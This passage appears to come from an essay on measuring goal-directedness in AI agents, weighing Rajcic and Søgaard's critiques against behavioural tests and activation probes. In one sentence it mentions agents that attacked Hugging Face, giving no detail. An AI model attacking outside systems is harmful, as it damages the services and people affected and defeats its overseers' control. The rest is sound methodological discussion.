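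In all three cases, the random result, the actual result and the best possible result are the same, so the formula used by Everitt and colleagues divides zero by zero. This is another reason to choose a different test, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the approach could in theory handle such cases because it takes abilities into account.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or just something yellow. An experimenter can distinguish any two of these goals by finding a situation where they lead to different behaviour, such as a maze with a yellow block and a piece of white cheese. Brown and Young did much the same when they made agents choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape. But some distinctions will always remain untested, so an experiment can narrow down a goal but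 never specify it completely.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that respond to each other. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. An experimenter can replace one mouse with a simple program and measure the other, but this might miss goals that the mice have only when they are together. This matters for cases like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The difficulty of the calculation is a serious practical limit, although a quantity that is hard to calculate can still have a definite value.

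Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion seems half right. A score does depend on the variables and tests as well as the system. But a car's fuel consumption also depends on the route and speed that a tester chooses, and two testers who make the same choices will get the same figure. The measurements can be objective in that ordinary sense. Rajcic and Søgaard successfully challenge the idea that a single number can describe how goal-directed a system is, whatever the goal and the circumstances. They accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions.

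The probe results also count against the view that a goal is only an observer's way of summarising behaviour, since that view gives little reason to expect the activations to contain a rough map with the goal marked on it. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Their probes did no better than chance at telling from a network's weights which task it had learned.

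That is evidence against a universal code for goals that would work across networks. Arghal and colleagues needed only a probe fitted to one model's activations, and their results show that such a probe can recover a good deal. But the probe recovered only where things were, and they needed the model's behaviour to connect those locations with its goal. Probes therefore make it easier for an observer to attribute goals to a model, but the observer is still needed.

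The choice of variables is a problem for all of these methods, as it is for Markov blankets. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, with a flexible enough utility function, their measure counts any agent that never acts at random as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. They therefore think it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Everitt and colleagues have to divide each task into subtasks, and Arghal and colleagues had to decide what their probes should detect. Even a world-model extracted from behaviour uses a particular set of variables. Levine mentions work by John Wentworth and David Lorell on when two models that make the same predictions must have variables that can be translated into each other.

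These methods can expose a bad choice of variables because their predictions can fail. An investigator who scored the distracted mover only on reaching the goal would expect it to do equally well wherever the key was. It heads for the goal 95% of the time in one case and 65% in the other, which would give the investigator a reason to add the key's position as a variable. But if nobody had recorded where the key was, the extra mistakes would look like random noise.
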